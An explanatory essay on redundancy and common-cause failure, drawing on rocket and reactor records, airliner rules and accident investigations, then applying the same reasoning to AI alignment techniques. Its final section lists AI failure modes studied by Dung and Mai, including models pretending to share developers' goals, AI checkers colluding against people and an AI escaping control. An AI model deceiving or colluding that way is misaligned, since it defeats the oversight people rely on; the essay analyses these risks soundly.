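Other rockets provide far more failures to study. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. The systems that had flown at least five times failed in 28 per cent of their first five launches, compared with 7 per cent of all launches. For the rockets they studied in detail, the failure rate halved about every 40 flights while engineers were finding and fixing the early faults.

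A rocket's early risk depended heavily on how new its design was. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the early risk of the Soviet Soyuz family, developed in a great hurry, was about ten times what known faults would have caused. They put the ratio at about three for the American Atlas and about one for the Delta, which was based on an earlier rocket, the Thor. The Thor had failed on five of its first ten launches, and the Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

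These ratios are rough. Most of the rockets had no risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the "known" risk from the shape of each failure record. They also measured a rocket's early reliability by its first ten failures, and admit that other methods give quite different answers. But they are surely right that a calculation for an unflown design needs a margin for faults that nobody has found. They suggest adding a margin equal to the calculated risk for a cautious design based on proven technology, about four times that risk for a project like the Shuttle, and up to nine times for a rushed and very novel one. They would add nothing after about 125 flights if the failure rate has levelled off.

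### Reactor meltdowns

In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, predicted that the core of a US reactor would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core meltdowns: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues also point out that the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. They conclude that the risk in 1975 was four to ten times what the study had calculated.

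Three accidents are too few to support such a definite conclusion. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, there is a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more when the average is 0.62, and a 2.5 per cent chance of three or fewer when the average is 8.8. Dividing 15,080 by these averages gives a 95 per cent range from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. The study's prediction of 1 in 20,000 is just inside this range, so it could have been right, but at that rate there was only about a 4 per cent chance of three or more accidents.

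The factor of ten is even less reliable, because it comes from a period chosen to end with an accident, which overstates the accident rate. A standard correction leaves out that accident, which gives a rate of one in 4,000 reactor-years and lowers the ratio from ten to five.

The result also depends on what counts as one event. Most accounts agree that the Fukushima accident melted the cores of three reactors. Benjamin and colleagues mention two reactors and a pool of spent fuel, but count the accident once. The prediction was for each reactor separately, so the matching count is five melted cores. But the three at Fukushima had one cause, so they provide less information about the rate than three separate accidents would. It is probably fairest to estimate the rate from the number of melted cores and judge its uncertainty from the number of accidents.

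No commercial reactor core has melted since Fukushima. The world has added roughly 435 reactor-years a year, for a total of about 21,000 by late 2026, so the ratios have fallen:

| | To the end of 2012 | To late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | 15,080 | about 21,000 |
| Rate, counting 3 accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 95 per cent range for accidents | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400 |
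| Rate, counting 5 melted cores | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Accidents compared with the prediction | 4 times | 2.9 times |
| Melted cores compared with the prediction | 6.6 times | 4.8 times |

At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 9 per cent. Counting less complete meltdowns would raise the rates again. The table omits the accidents at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, in which some fuel melted.

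The worldwide record is also an imperfect test of the study's prediction, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with very different weaknesses. US commercial plants have had one of the three accidents in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. A worldwide average also mixes older plants with ones that operators improved after each accident.

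Benjamin and colleagues argue that the study was about right on the risks it included. It didn't account for the poor instruments that misled operators at Three Mile Island, and analysts at the time didn't model harmful operator actions like those at Chernobyl. That leaves Fukushima as the only accident from a known risk, a rate of one in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. But one accident is too few to confirm a rate, and people living near a reactor need to know the total risk, including risks the analysts left out.

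The evidence therefore suggests that the 1975 figure was too low by a factor of about three to five, but doesn't rule out that it was right. Such an error is small compared with those in the Shuttle estimates. It is also small compared with the factors of 40 or more that can come from wrongly assuming that failures are independent, perhaps because the 1975 study included some common-cause failures.

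### One in a billion hours

Airliners have the best record of any system whose makers calculate very small failure probabilities. Under the main US and European rules, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which official guidance interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can destroy the aircraft. Europe's rules have long stated this second requirement explicitly, and the FAA added it to the text of its regulation in 2024. The 2024 rule also restricts hidden faults of the kind that worried the FAA in the Boeing 737's rudder control.

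The ban on single failures protects against errors in the calculation, because a manufacturer can't satisfy it by claiming that one valve is reliable enough. Some parts, such as the heavy spinning discs inside an engine, can't have a backup. Separate rules for these parts rely on careful manufacture, inspection and replacement after a fixed number of flights.

The earlier derivation of the billion-hour figure used the lifetime of a fleet, but the official guidance uses the accident record. Failed aircraft systems had been causing about one serious accident in 10 million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do at least as well. They divided that accident rate among the same 100 or so potentially catastrophic failures.

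We can check the total rate of catastrophic failures against accident records, but not the rate the manufacturer calculated for any particular failure. Airline jets flew roughly half a billion hours in the 2010s, so the standard would have allowed about 50 catastrophic accidents from failed systems. Investigators attributed only a handful of fatal jet crashes in that decade mainly to such failures, which is several times better than the standard requires.

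Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, an automatic system pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe should have prevented this, but Boeing hadn't classified the malfunction as catastrophic because it assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. The aircraft's protection therefore depended on the pilots, whose probability of failure Boeing had badly underestimated.

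### Two engines over the ocean

Long flights by twin-engine aircraft are a more direct test of whether the failure probabilities of two layers can be multiplied. Until 1985, US rules generally required these aircraft to stay within an hour of an airport at single-engine speed. Regulators then began to allow two hours, later allowed three, and now allow more than five for some aircraft.

Two-engine aircraft allowed to fly up to three hours from a diversion airport must normally use a type of engine that shuts down in flight no more than once in 50,000 engine-hours. At that rate, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down on a seven-hour flight is 14/50,000, or about 1 in 3,600. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 3/50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen on about 1 flight in 60 million. Modern engines shut down perhaps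 ten times less often than the rule allows, which would make a double failure a hundred times rarer.

Airlines have flown many millions of these flights without losing an airliner to two unrelated engine failures. But both engines have stopped for a shared reason. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because of a leak, and the pilots glided to an airfield in the Azores, saving all 306 people on board. For 10 million flights, the calculation would give a 1 in 6 chance of at least one double failure at the permitted shutdown rate, and about 1 in 600 with modern engines.

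As in the beta-factor model, the remaining risk comes mostly from shared causes. Regulators evidently understood this. Besides setting a maximum shutdown rate, their rules for these flights generally prevent the same mechanic from working on both engines during one maintenance visit, since a mistake made on one could be repeated on the other. The good record supports the rules as a whole, including those that prevent shared causes. It doesn't show that relying on multiplied failure probabilities alone would have been safe.

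### Experience or calculation

Downer doubts that calculation deserves much credit for the safety of airliners. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable but asks how anyone could have known this in advance, when neither tests nor calculations could prove it.

He answers that manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new airliner uses many parts and ideas from older ones that have flown for millions of hours, so their service records are a reasonable guide to how it will behave. Rare faults show up in large fleets, investigators find the causes, and manufacturers correct them in existing and future aircraft. On this account, the billion-hour calculation seems accurate because people already knew how reliable the machines were. Service records are a poorer guide for nuclear power, because there are few reactors, their designs vary, and their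 accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much from.

The Delta rocket's success fits this argument, and so do the failures of a new type of battery in Boeing's 787. Before regulators approved the aircraft, Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within nine days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. That is at least 200 times the calculated rate. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box.

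Engineers can reply that predicting the accident rate isn't the main purpose of the calculation. Drawing a fault tree helps a designer see where one leak could disable two hydraulic systems, and the designer can move a pipe even if every probability in the tree is wrong. The failure rates used in the calculation also come largely from service records, so calculation is one way to apply that experience to a new design.

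Their best example is probably the Boeing 777. Earlier twin-engine airliners had to build up a service record before they could fly routes up to three hours from an airport, but the FAA approved the 777 for such routes when it entered service in 1995, based on analysis and an unusually demanding test programme. It flew for 18 years before its first fatal crash, which investigators blamed mainly on the crew's handling of the approach. Downer could answer that Boeing and its engine makers had already spent decades building similar machines, but the 777 still shows that good analysis and testing can replace some of the experience that regulators would otherwise demand.

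Downer's argument is a stronger reason to distrust calculated failure rates than to stop calculating them. Boeing had little relevant experience on which to base its estimate of the 787 battery's failure rate, and the estimate was wrong by a factor of hundreds, even though the company's analysis had worked well elsewhere.

Reactor designers have less operating experience to test their predictions against. Commercial reactors have run for about 180 million hours in total, about as long as airline jets fly in three years. Developers of some newer reactors calculate that a core would suffer serious damage less than once in a million reactor-years. By the 3/n rule, confirming that would take 3 million reactor-years without serious core damage, or about 7,000 years for a fleet as large as today's.

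## What accident investigations show about layers failing together

Failure rates can show that layers fail together more often than a calculation predicted, but not how. Investigators can often find out how from a single accident. In the four accidents described here, cold weather, a flood, a maintenance mistake and flying metal each caused layers that people had counted as separate to fail together.

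### Challenger: two seals in one joint

NASA stacked each Shuttle booster from steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The second ring was supposed to hold if hot gas got past the first. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first proposed two different kinds of seal, which would have responded differently to errors in assembly. It later switched to two of the same kind, with NASA's agreement.

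The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that engineers had known since 1977 that the rings were linked. A pressure test that year showed that the joint opened when it should have closed, which could make the second ring lose contact with the metal. Thiokol said in August 1985 that the second ring would seal if the first failed within 170 milliseconds of ignition, but would have only a slight chance of sealing if the first failed after 330 milliseconds. In the chain rule, the second ring's failure probability therefore depends on when the first ring fails, as well as whether it fails.

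Cold affected both rings, because cold rubber springs back slowly when the metal moves away from it. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. The joint finished opening within 0.6 seconds. When Challenger launched in January 1986, the joint that failed was about 28°F (−2°C) at its coldest point.

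The second ring may have failed before launch. It passed a pressure check when the segments were joined, but a U.S. House committee concluded that stiff rubber or ice later moved it out of place.

NASA stopped classifying the joint as redundant in December 1982, but its managers kept relying on the second ring. In January 1985, on the coldest flight until then, hot gas got past the first ring in two of these joints. A review for senior officials the next month called the damage acceptable, partly because of "redundancy".

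Checking the rings for leaks probably did some harm too. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and NASA raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty protecting the joint couldn't hide a leak. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the first ring. The share of flights with signs of trouble at these joints rose from 14 to 56 per cent, though the later flights also included the coldest ones.

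In April 1985, on a 75°F day, the first ring in one of the nozzle joints failed completely, but the second ring held. On Challenger, neither ring held. Smoke came out of the joint within a second of ignition, but no flame appeared until 58 seconds into the flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought that debris from the burning fuel might have plugged the gap until then, acting as a last layer of protection that nobody had designed.

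### Fukushima Daiichi: one flood

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most cooling systems need electricity. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had outside power lines, diesel generators and batteries to supply it. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside power. According to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, which owned the plant, the reactors shut down automatically and the generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site.

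The layers failed together mainly because much of the emergency equipment was in basements near the sea, including the switchgear that connects generators to pumps. Some generators stayed dry but couldn't deliver power because water had reached their switchgear. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries. With seawater in the basements, a reactor was nearly certain to lose both of its generators, however reliable each one was on its own.

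Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pumps because steam from the reactor condensed in it and the water flowed back by gravity. But losing battery power triggered a circuit meant to isolate a burst pipe, which closed the condenser's valves. The flood also weakened the human layer of protection, because the operators had lost their instruments. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) reports that they were inclined to think the condenser had stopped, but this didn't reach the emergency headquarters as the control room's general view.

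Investigators for Japan's parliament suspected that the earthquake disabled one of Unit 1's emergency power systems before the tsunami arrived. The Nuclear Regulation Authority later compared the timing of the power loss and the flooding, and concluded that the tsunami caused the loss.

In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi site, where the main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and managers asked for more study. The general danger of flooding was already well known, since a storm in 1999 had flooded safety equipment at the Blayais nuclear plant in France. TEPCO points out that no guideline for tsunami heights existed when Fukushima Daiichi was licensed.

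One of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. It was on higher ground at Unit 6 and was cooled by air instead of seawater. Workers shared its power between Units 5 and 6, and neither reactor melted down. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A* describes how crews used fire engines to pump water into Units 1 to 3, but the water came too late to save the cores.

### Eastern 855: one omission on three engines

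On 5 May 1983, a three-engined Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people on board. Overnight, mechanics had replaced the magnetic plug that catches metal particles in each engine's oil system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), each plug should have had two rubber rings, either of which would have prevented a leak, but all six rings were missing.

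Two mechanics had done the work, one on the tail engine and the other on the two wing engines. They usually collected plugs from the foreman's office with the rings already fitted. That night the office had none, so one mechanic got three from the stockroom, in sealed packages tagged as serviceable. Both men assumed the rings were already fitted. Rules that stop one mechanic from working on both engines of an aircraft wouldn't have prevented this, because different mechanics made the same assumption about parts from the same stockroom.

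Two checks also failed. The work card required new rings, and a mechanic signed for them although they had not been fitted. The mechanics then turned each engine with its starter for about 10 seconds and saw no leak, but the airline later found that a leak took about 20 seconds to show.

In flight, the tail engine lost oil pressure first. The crew shut it down and turned back to Miami. Then the gauges showed no oil in any of the three engines. The captain thought the odds of that were "one in millions", so the crew suspected the gauges and asked whether they shared a power supply. Both wing engines soon stopped. The crew were right to think a shared cause more likely than three independent failures, but the fault was not in the gauges. The NTSB considered their reasoning logical and thought they could have done little else in the time they had.

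The airline and the FAA already knew of 12 incidents in 20 months involving missing plugs, badly fitted plugs or faulty rings. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) criticised the FAA for treating each one as an isolated event. The airline's engineers estimated that mechanics had changed more than 100,000 plugs since October 1981. Eleven of the incidents happened in that period, which is about one known error per 9,000 plugs. If errors were independent, all three engines would have one on about 1 check in 750 billion. The airline had done roughly 33,000 three-engine checks when all three engines had an error at once.

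The tail engine saved the aircraft because the crew had shut it down early. It restarted on the third attempt, about 4,000 feet above the sea. It had less oil than the two engines that had failed. A small separate turbine had powered the controls during the glide, and nobody was hurt.

A diver's gas supplies can share a fault in a similar way. If one compressor fills the main cylinder, the reserve and the buddy's cylinder with air containing carbon monoxide, none of the gas is safe, even if every regulator works.

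### United 232: three systems in one tail

Three hydraulic systems, each with its own fluid, moved the control surfaces of a DC-10. On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart in flight, and fragments disabled all three systems, according to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*. Pipes from all three ran through the tail, close to the engine.

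The next day, the director of a private safety institute told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fear of Flying*, that design engineers expected a total hydraulic failure "something like once every 300 years". That estimate might be reasonable for three unrelated leaks, but one burst engine was enough to cause all three, and engines had burst before. In 1985, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had also lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a bulkhead in the tail failed, and 520 people died.

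The NTSB blamed United's inspection process for missing a crack in the engine's fan disc. Albright, in *case study united airlines 232*, blames the way the FAA certified the aircraft, since one engine's failure shouldn't have been able to disable every hydraulic system. Albright's point matters more for estimating the risk, because a better inspection would have prevented this accident, but another burst engine could still have cut all three systems.

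The two wing engines still worked, and the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* describes how the crew kept minimal control of the aircraft by varying the thrust of each. A DC-10 instructor who happened to be a passenger helped with the throttles. The aircraft crashed while landing at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 111 people, but 185 survived. No analyst would have counted steering with the engines as a layer of protection, because no procedure for it existed and pilots in later simulations couldn't land reliably. A list of layers can therefore omit actions that save lives, as well as shared causes of failure.

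### How an added safeguard can do harm

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding safeguards can make a system more dangerous if it is both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it. A new safeguard brings its own valves, sensors and alarms, and it connects parts that were previously unconnected. Perrow therefore expected these systems to have occasional accidents even if everyone did their job well.

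The partial meltdown at Fermi 1 in 1966 fits Perrow's account. The reactor's builders had added metal plates at the bottom of the vessel as an extra precaution against melting fuel, and one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The closing of Unit 1's condenser valves at Fukushima also fits, since a safeguard against burst pipes disabled one against overheating.

The other three accidents fit less well. Hydraulic pipes that run close together and missing rubber rings aren't hard to understand. NASA's engineers understood the danger at the booster joints well enough to object to it. The problem was more that people didn't act on what they knew.

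Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict how often accidents should happen. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* contrasts it with high reliability theory, which holds that good organisation and an obsession with preventing failure can avoid accidents. That theory is similarly hard to test if its supporters can always conclude after an accident that the organisation wasn't highly reliable.

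Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), about guarding nuclear sites, describes three ways redundancy itself can backfire. The first is a hidden common failure, including one that the backup introduces. For example, an extra guard might be a saboteur.

Some invented figures show how this can outweigh the benefit. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of an outside attack, each guard independently fails to stop it 1 time in 10, and each guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a saboteur who will succeed. The expected disasters per 10,000 sites are then:

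| Guards | From outside attack | From a saboteur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each of the first three guards makes the site much safer. Each additional guard adds more risk than it removes, even though the guards' failures to stop an attack are fully independent.

Sagan's second way is shirking, which experiments have found in some shared tasks but not others. Eastern's mechanics thought that the day shift or a technician was replacing the rings. The third way is greater risk-taking, which the parachuting record only partly supports. Challenger is a clearer case, since managers accepted damage to the first ring partly because there was a second.

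### Separate, different and tested backups

None of this shows that fewer layers would have been safer. Eastern's aircraft landed safely after all 12 earlier incidents, including eight in which the crew shut down an engine. Those eight flights would probably have ended in forced landings on water or land if the aircraft had had only one engine.

The layers that survived the four accidents were ones that the shared cause couldn't reach, or reached too late to stop them working. The generator at Unit 6 was on higher ground than most of the others and didn't need seawater. Eastern's tail engine wasn't running while the other two failed. The DC-10's wing engines were a long way from the one that burst.

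Engineers seem to have drawn this conclusion too. After the United crash, the DC-10's manufacturer fitted a valve that could shut off the tail section of one hydraulic system, so that a leak there wouldn't drain the rest of that system. It didn't add a fourth system, which wouldn't have helped much if it ran through the same part of the tail. NASA did add a third O-ring to the booster joints, but that ring alone would have been as cold as the other two. NASA also added heaters to keep the rubber warm and a metal lip to limit how far the joints opened. The new joints didn't fail on any of the 110 later flights, though by the 3/n rule that record only rules out failure rates above about 1 flight in 37.

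Testing a backup helps only if the test resembles the emergency. Thiokol fired its test motors horizontally, and the coldest joint in those tests was 40°F, 12 degrees warmer than the one that failed on Challenger. After Flight 855, Eastern required mechanics to turn each engine for at least 30 seconds and packed the rings separately from the plugs, so that a mechanic had to fit them. The airline had no more engine shutdowns from badly fitted plugs in the months before the NTSB finished its report.

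Separation and diversity add weight and require more kinds of spare parts and more training. Perrow could fairly add that a different kind of backup is one more thing for operators to understand. Neither measure stops people from taking more risks because a backup exists. One remedy is to treat any use of the backup as a failure that needs fixing before the next flight. NASA tried this in July 1985, after learning that the second nozzle ring had been needed that April. It made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. Managers testified that they had waived it for Challenger's last flight too, but the presidential commission found no record of that waiver.

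### What accident reports leave out

Accidents look more predictable afterwards. The commission treated NASA's repeated waivers as a warning that managers had ignored. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had gradually come to see the damage as normal. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) also describes a system in which waivers were routine, because NASA needed one for every item on its list of critical parts. One NASA official had considered the boosters among the program's least worrying parts. To judge how strong a warning the joint's waiver was, an analyst would also need to look at the items that had waivers and never failed.

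Managers made this kind of mistake the night before Challenger's launch. They looked at the temperatures of past flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at temperatures from 53 to 75°F. But they had left out the flights without damage. All 4 flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. That figure partly reflects hindsight, because nobody had chosen the dividing line in advance.

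Selection also makes it hard to estimate how often layers fail together. Suppose that each of Eastern's 12 earlier incidents affected one engine. Adding the three engines affected on Flight 855 makes 15, so 20 per cent of the failures happened together. The day before the accident, the same calculation would have given zero, which was clearly too low. But 20 per cent is probably too high for airlines in general, since people examined the list only because of the accident.

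The report on a failed system also gives little information about similar systems that survived. The 2011 tsunami reached three other Japanese nuclear plants, Fukushima Daini, Onagawa and Tokai, and none of them had a meltdown. Daini kept one outside power line, and Onagawa stood on higher ground. Tokai lost one of its three generators, but a recently raised wall protected the pumps that cooled the other two. Wave heights differed between the sites, so the four plants don't give a failure rate of 1 in 4. But anyone who studied only Fukushima Daiichi couldn't tell how often such layers work.

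## Judged probabilities where no failure record exists, and the case of AI

Some feared catastrophes have never happened, such as an advanced AI system escaping its developers' control and doing harm on a huge scale. Unlike with Challenger and Fukushima, investigators have no accident to learn from. An analyst can still list the safeguards and multiply their probabilities of failure, but each probability is then a judgement.

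Using judged probabilities makes their product less reliable in two ways. If a single expert supplies all the figures, one wrong belief can bias them all in the same direction. The chain rule also requires an estimate of how often the third layer fails after the first two have failed, which the expert can make only by imagining a situation nobody has seen.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. He divided the race into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each, which comes to 1.6 per cent for all six. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, gave him about 75 per cent, and he went on to win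 the nomination.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, used this example to describe what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". He listed three main mistakes:

1. Forecasters judge each stage as it looks today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. Even people who know this find it hard to change their minds far enough about something they have only imagined.
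2. Forecasters avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. If ten stages each have a 95 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, all ten happen 60 per cent of the time. Somebody who never goes above 80 per cent will put it at 11 per cent, and a sceptic can lower the answer further by listing more stages.
3. Forecasters overlook other routes to the same outcome, which don't pass through all the stages.

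Silver's 2 per cent may still have been a reasonable forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. If Trump had a 75 per cent chance of passing the last two stages together once he had passed the first four, an overall chance of 1.6 per cent would mean that he had only a 2 per cent chance of passing those four, rather than the 6 per cent implied by Silver's figures. A forecaster can therefore get the overall chance right with the wrong figure for every stage, but will then be badly wrong about the later stages when the earlier ones happen.

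Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. He had also considered other routes to revival and thought them too unlikely to matter.

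Kaufman is right that the chain rule is valid, so a wrong answer must come from wrong inputs or from leaving out a route. But he concedes that it is "really hard" to react to imagined events as strongly as to real ones, and he takes predictions made this way less seriously for that reason.

There is little evidence on how well the method works in practice. Yudkowsky gave only two examples, and for one of them, cryonics, nobody yet knows whether it will work. Kaufman points out that people often estimate what share of potential customers will buy something by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and he says this works fairly well. But a business can measure these conditional shares directly, by counting how many people reach each step and how many go on to the next. An expert judging safeguards that have never failed together has no such counts and has to imagine the conditions instead.

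### Judging a third layer after two have failed

When several safeguards protect against a catastrophe, the stages are the failures of each layer. Overlooking a route to the catastrophe always makes the estimated risk too low. If the failures are positively correlated, so does failing to update each layer's probability of failure on the failures before it. Avoiding extreme probabilities can make the estimate too high or too low. If a layer really fails 1 time in 1,000 and a cautious expert estimates 1 in 20, the product will be too high. But if the third layer is almost certain to fail after the first two have, an expert who won't go above 50 per cent will make the product too low.

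Here is an invented example of how far an expert should update. The expert is 95 per cent sure that the designers of three safeguards understood the danger. If they did, each safeguard fails 1 time in 10, independently of the others. If they misunderstood it, each fails 9 times in 10. Every failure is then evidence that they misunderstood:

| | Chance that the designers misunderstood | Chance that the next layer fails |
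|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 5% | 14% |
| After one failure | 32% | 36% |
| After two failures | 81% | 75% |

All three layers fail with probability 0.14 × 0.36 × 0.75, or 3.7 per cent. An expert who used 14 per cent for every layer would get 0.27 per cent, 14 times too low. An expert who raised the second and third figures only halfway, to 25 and 44 per cent, would get 1.5 per cent, less than half the right answer.

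The expert who used 14 per cent three times judged each layer correctly on its own, but pictured the third layer under the conditions that most likely hold. The chain rule requires the probability that the third layer fails when the first two have already failed. A diving instructor could easily make the same mistake when judging emergency ascents, by picturing a calm diver with a clear way up. In the earlier example with trapped and panicking divers, the ascent failed 20 per cent of the time overall but 84 per cent of the time after the reserve and the buddy had failed.

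Even with several experts, an analyst can get the wrong estimate by combining their answers in the wrong order. Suppose one expert thinks that each of three layers would fail 90 per cent of the time after the earlier ones had failed, and another says 10 per cent. Averaging their answers layer by layer gives 50 per cent for each layer, and a 12.5 per cent chance that all three fail. Multiplying each expert's figures first gives 72.9 and 0.1 per cent, which average 36.5 per cent. The second method is right if the analyst thinks the two experts are equally likely to be correct, because an expert who is wrong about the first layer is probably wrong about the others for the same reason.

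### Seven techniques for aligning AI

Alignment techniques are methods of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai asked which of these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They began by contrasting two sets of ten techniques. In both sets, each technique fails 1 time in 10, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail.

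If the ten techniques fail independently, they all fail 1 time in 10 billion. If they always fail together, they do so 1 time in 10, and the last nine add no protection. The developers would then be better off with a single technique that failed 1 time in 100.

Real techniques are probably somewhere in between, but even a little dependence removes most of the benefit. In the beta-factor model described earlier, if shared causes produce just 1 per cent of each technique's failures, all ten fail together about 1 time in 1,000, which is ten million times as often as if they were independent. If shared causes produce 10 per cent of the failures, the ten together are no better than the single technique that fails 1 time in 100.

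Nobody can measure these fractions for AI systems that don't exist yet, so Dung and Mai compared the techniques' failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following principles that people have written.
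- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its teacher.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
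- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system to do what the person and the weaker systems can do together. The process then repeats.

They also chose seven failure modes:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, usually because it makes their systems less capable.
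- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models start pretending to share their developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should be checking each other cooperate against people.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
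- Bad generalisation: what a model learns in alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

This is their assessment, where "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
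| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Their written discussion is harsher in places. They suggest that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, and call capability a failure mode of Scientist AI.

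The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train AI, but they share five of the seven failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six. An analyst following layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would probably count all three techniques as one layer, much as LOPA counts a work group only once. If each technique failed 1 time in 10, the estimated chance of all three failing would then be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

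Bad generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI. Of the 21 pairs of techniques, 16 share at least one definite failure mode, and the other five all include Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one failure mode, bad generalisation. Debate might expose a deceptive model, and representation engineering doesn't depend on people being able to judge the model's work. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose system.

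In Dung and Mai's table, Scientist AI and representation engineering overlap even less, with no failure mode in common. But Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to build it, and it gives no protection unless it is built. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that governments fund this kind of work, because publicly funded projects face less competitive pressure.

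### From shared failure modes to a probability

The probability that two techniques fail together depends on how likely their shared failure modes are, not just on how many they share. Suppose alignment training has a 10 per cent chance of generalising badly, and debate and representation engineering both fail if it does. There is then at least a 10 per cent chance that both fail, even though they share only one failure mode. Two techniques with five failure modes in common could be safer if all five were very unlikely.

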